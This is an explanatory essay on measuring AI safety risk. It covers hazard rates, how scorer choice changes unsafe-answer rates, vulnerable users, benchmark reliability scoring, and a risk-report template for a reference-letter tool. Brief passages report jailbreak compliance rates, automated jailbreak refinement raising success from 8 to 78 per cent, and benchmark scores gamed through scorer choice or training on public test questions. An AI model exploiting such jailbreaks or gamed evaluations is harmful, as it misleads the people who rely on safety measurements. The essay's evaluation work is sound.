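The correct frequencies are about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, so the model answers sexual requests about six times as often as violent ones. The printed figures wrongly show it answering violent requests almost ten times as often as sexual ones. The corrected result is closer to the description in the paper's appendix. It also supports the argument well, since the model refuses the two kinds of request at similar rates.

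The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts in the same category, although real requests may be milder or better disguised. It also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical.

They add that the correction preserves the ranking of models, but this is certain only within one category. In an invented example, model A answers 10 per cent of hateful requests and 20 per cent of sexual ones, while model B answers 25 per cent and 10 per cent. A has the lower average, 15 per cent against 17.5. But with the prevalences in the table, A answers about 1,200 such requests per 100,000, and B about 630.

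### From exposure to risk

Even the corrected figures measure only exposure, which is how often people receive such content. They don't measure what readers do next or how bad the result is. The 901 sexual answers might all go to adults who asked for them and do less damage than the one answer about self-harm.

Yu and colleagues estimate a platform's yearly costs from copyright lawsuits by multiplying five numbers, only one of which comes from a benchmark. In that benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo complied with 0.6 per cent of jailbreak prompts asking for copyright violations. A tester also needs the other four numbers: the share of real requests that look like jailbreaks (1 per cent), the share of violations that lead to a lawsuit (0.2 per cent), the platform's yearly requests (3.65 million), and a typical award ($31,591). The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

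Two of the other figures are doubtful. The share of violations that leads to a lawsuit, 0.2 per cent, is the number of American copyright cases divided by the number of takedown notices. Few of a chatbot's violations would lead to a notice, so this share is probably much too high. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, but calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the spread that Yu and colleagues report would make the ordinary average about 13 times as large. The first error would make the estimate too high and the second would make it too low. The estimate is only meant to illustrate the method.

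Yu and colleagues' other example concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5 per cent of the time. The researchers still estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator could use this estimate to decide which company to investigate first. It would be a poor guide for a parent choosing between the two chatbots, because a product's popularity doesn't make it more dangerous to one child.

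### The same answers with different scorers

A hazard rate depends heavily on what the testers count as hazardous. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks whose categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They gave each benchmark's prompts to 13 open models and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' scorers. A scorer consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold. These are the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

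| Scorer | What makes an answer unsafe | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some kind of answer | 97 per cent |
| StrongREJECT | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 45 per cent |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 35 per cent |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies with a request that breaks the policy | 29 per cent |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 12 per cent |

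A supplier could therefore lower its published rate from 97 to 12 per cent by changing only the scorer. It wouldn't have to lie, because each scorer uses its own definition of "unsafe". A customer who saw only the percentage couldn't tell whether the model was safer or the scorer was more lenient.

Results typically varied by about 16 percentage points across scorers and 10 across prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank across tests, but one model adapted for finance moved nine places.

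Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. On a scale where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated, average agreement was 0.84 for fraud, 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy. Hate is the closest of these categories to stereotyping, so the company should be especially careful about relying on a single benchmark's ranking to choose a model for its letter tool.

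### Measures of the model and measures of people

Researchers usually take their measurements a long way from the people who could be harmed. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy, from 257 papers. They found that 57.3 per cent measured the model and 42.6 per cent its output, while only 25.4 per cent measured the interaction between users and the output. (Some measured more than one.)

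They connect measurements to harm through a chain. A component of the system has an attribute, and a measure puts a number on it. A criterion sets the acceptable limit. If the attribute goes beyond the limit, the system is in a hazardous state, which may lead to harm. In the letter tool, the component is the model, and the attribute is how it describes women compared with men. The measure could be the difference in the share of agentic sentences, with a limit of two percentage points. A difference of five points would then be a hazard, and a lost job would be a harm. (The figures are invented.)

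Most of the measures don't complete this chain. Only 26.9 per cent came with a criterion for judging whether a result was acceptable. Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm users experienced. None of the 104 measures linked to representational harm covered the interaction between users and output, which is where a recruiter might come to think less of women engineers. The survey includes only computing research collected by February 2024, so it misses later work such as the experiment in which biased writing assistants changed their users' attitudes.

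Results also depend on which attribute testers measure. Ai2's *FairStress*, a benchmark from October 2026, showed that models explained their decisions about people differently for different demographic groups, even when the final choices appeared fair. Testers who recorded only the choices would have missed this difference.

Some newer tests measure only the model's behaviour, even though they appear to measure effects on people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, examines whether models support or undermine human flourishing. The researchers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and used a language model to judge how the models behaved. In 83 per cent of the cases that experts reviewed, most of the reviewers agreed with the judge. This is useful evidence about behaviour, but a simulated user can't lose a job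 or become lonelier, so the test can't measure those effects.

### Risk to particular users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, came closer to measuring risk. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. People with professional experience in those fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be in debt, chronically ill and isolated. For each answer, OpenAI's o3 rated the likelihood of harm, its severity and the safeguards, and gave a safety score from 1 to 7.

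The judge scored the same answers twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable, it stayed about the same or rose slightly. Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the client to the question so the models could adapt their advice. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, about a point below the score for a generic user.

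Likewise, a stereotyped reference letter would do more damage to a woman whose savings are about to run out than to one who already has another job offer.

But the likelihoods in this study are estimates made by a model. Nobody counted how many people followed the advice and came to harm, and the researchers did not compare the judge model's scores with experts' scores. The judge may have lowered the score for almost any advice to someone who was poor, ill and alone. The researchers could test this by checking whether it also marks down answers that experienced advisers consider suitable for that client. Until someone does, the study is better evidence that safety depends on the user than that these answers deserve a score of 3.

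### How far to trust a benchmark

A benchmark can also be unreliable. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's reliability as its ability to inform real decisions without failures, in a stated setting and for a specified time. The paper examines 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 remedies. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, multiplies the severity of each problem by its likelihood and gives points for remedies that reduce either.

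Developers may run a test repeatedly until they get a good score. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8 and assumes a likelihood of 1 unless the benchmark's makers act to reduce it. MLCommons restricts access to its AILuminate benchmark, which cuts the likelihood by 70 per cent. The risk, which is severity multiplied by likelihood, falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate's score rises by the difference of 0.56 points.

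AILuminate came first in BenchRisk's ranking, with an average of 74 out of 100 over five dimensions. Its lowest score was 51, for how completely it covers its subject. Several people who wrote BenchRisk also worked on AILuminate, as the paper discloses. The severities and likelihoods are expert guesses, and five reviewers who separately scored another benchmark agreed only moderately. The ranking therefore deserves less confidence than the list of problems, which any customer can use.

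The other benchmark, BBQ, is the test of social bias on which Claude Opus scored 99.7 per cent, and it got 0 for longevity. A developer could train a model on its public questions, deliberately or by accident, so a near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Keeping a test's questions secret protects against such training but makes the test harder for other researchers to check.

BenchRisk can't convert a hazard rate into a risk. Even if a benchmark avoided all 57 problems in BenchRisk, a customer could still learn from it only how often a model breaks a set of rules.

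### Why simple tests are still useful

Simple tests have practical advantages. Ghosh and colleagues use automatic judges because people can't rate thousands of answers for every model, and human ratings are hard to repeat. A developer can run an automatic test after every change to a model and find out within hours whether the model has become worse. Studying what happened to job candidates would take months, and by then some of them would have missed out on a job.

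Rismani and colleagues see measures as feedback that lets people intervene before a system drifts into harm. People can do this without knowing the exact probability of harm. If the share of stereotyped letters rises from 2 to 6 per cent after an update, the company should reverse the update before working out the number of lost jobs.

A hazard rate can set an upper limit on how often one known hazard does harm, provided the test resembles real use. If 2 per cent of letters have stereotyped wording, no more than 2 per cent can lose someone a job because of that wording. Yu and colleagues treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in actual use. The total risk can be higher than that rate because a test omits other hazards and determined attackers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 8 to 78 per cent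 in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement.

### What a report on risk has to contain

In their checklist for benchmark designers, Yu and colleagues ask for the risks that a test leaves out, reasons for its severity scale and the uncertainty in its results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want testers to publish the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and to show whether the conclusion survives a change of scorer. A claim about risk also needs evidence about the people and the setting. For the letter tool, a sufficient report might look like this (all details are invented):

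| What the report has to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The use, the people affected and the harm | Letters for employees applying elsewhere, who may lose a job |
| What counts as hazardous, who judges it and how often they are wrong | Reviewers compare each letter with one from the same notes under a name of the other sex, and a second team rechecks a sample |
| The hazard rate in real use, with its uncertainty | 100 of 5,000 letters, or 1.6 to 2.4 per cent |
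| How often the hazard leads to harm, with evidence | Panels read 40 to 60 per cent of letters, and the wording changes 0.5 to 2 per cent of their decisions in an experiment |
| The severity, with reasons | Three months without work on average, from a survey of applicants |
| The resulting risk, and who bears it | 6 to 58 lost jobs a year, nearly all of them women's |
| The tolerable level, and who set it | Five lost jobs a year, agreed with staff representatives |
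| What the tests left out, and when the result expires | Letters in Italian and effects on recruiters' opinions; valid until the model changes |

The company could conclude from this report that the tool is unsafe, even without a more precise figure, because the lowest estimate is already above the tolerable level.

The model's supplier couldn't write the whole report because it doesn't know who reads the letters or what those readers decide. It could provide the scoring rules and a hazard rate for letters in general, and the company would have to supply the rest. If the company can't find out how often the wording changes a decision, it can still publish the 2 per cent figure, as long as it calls it a hazard rate.
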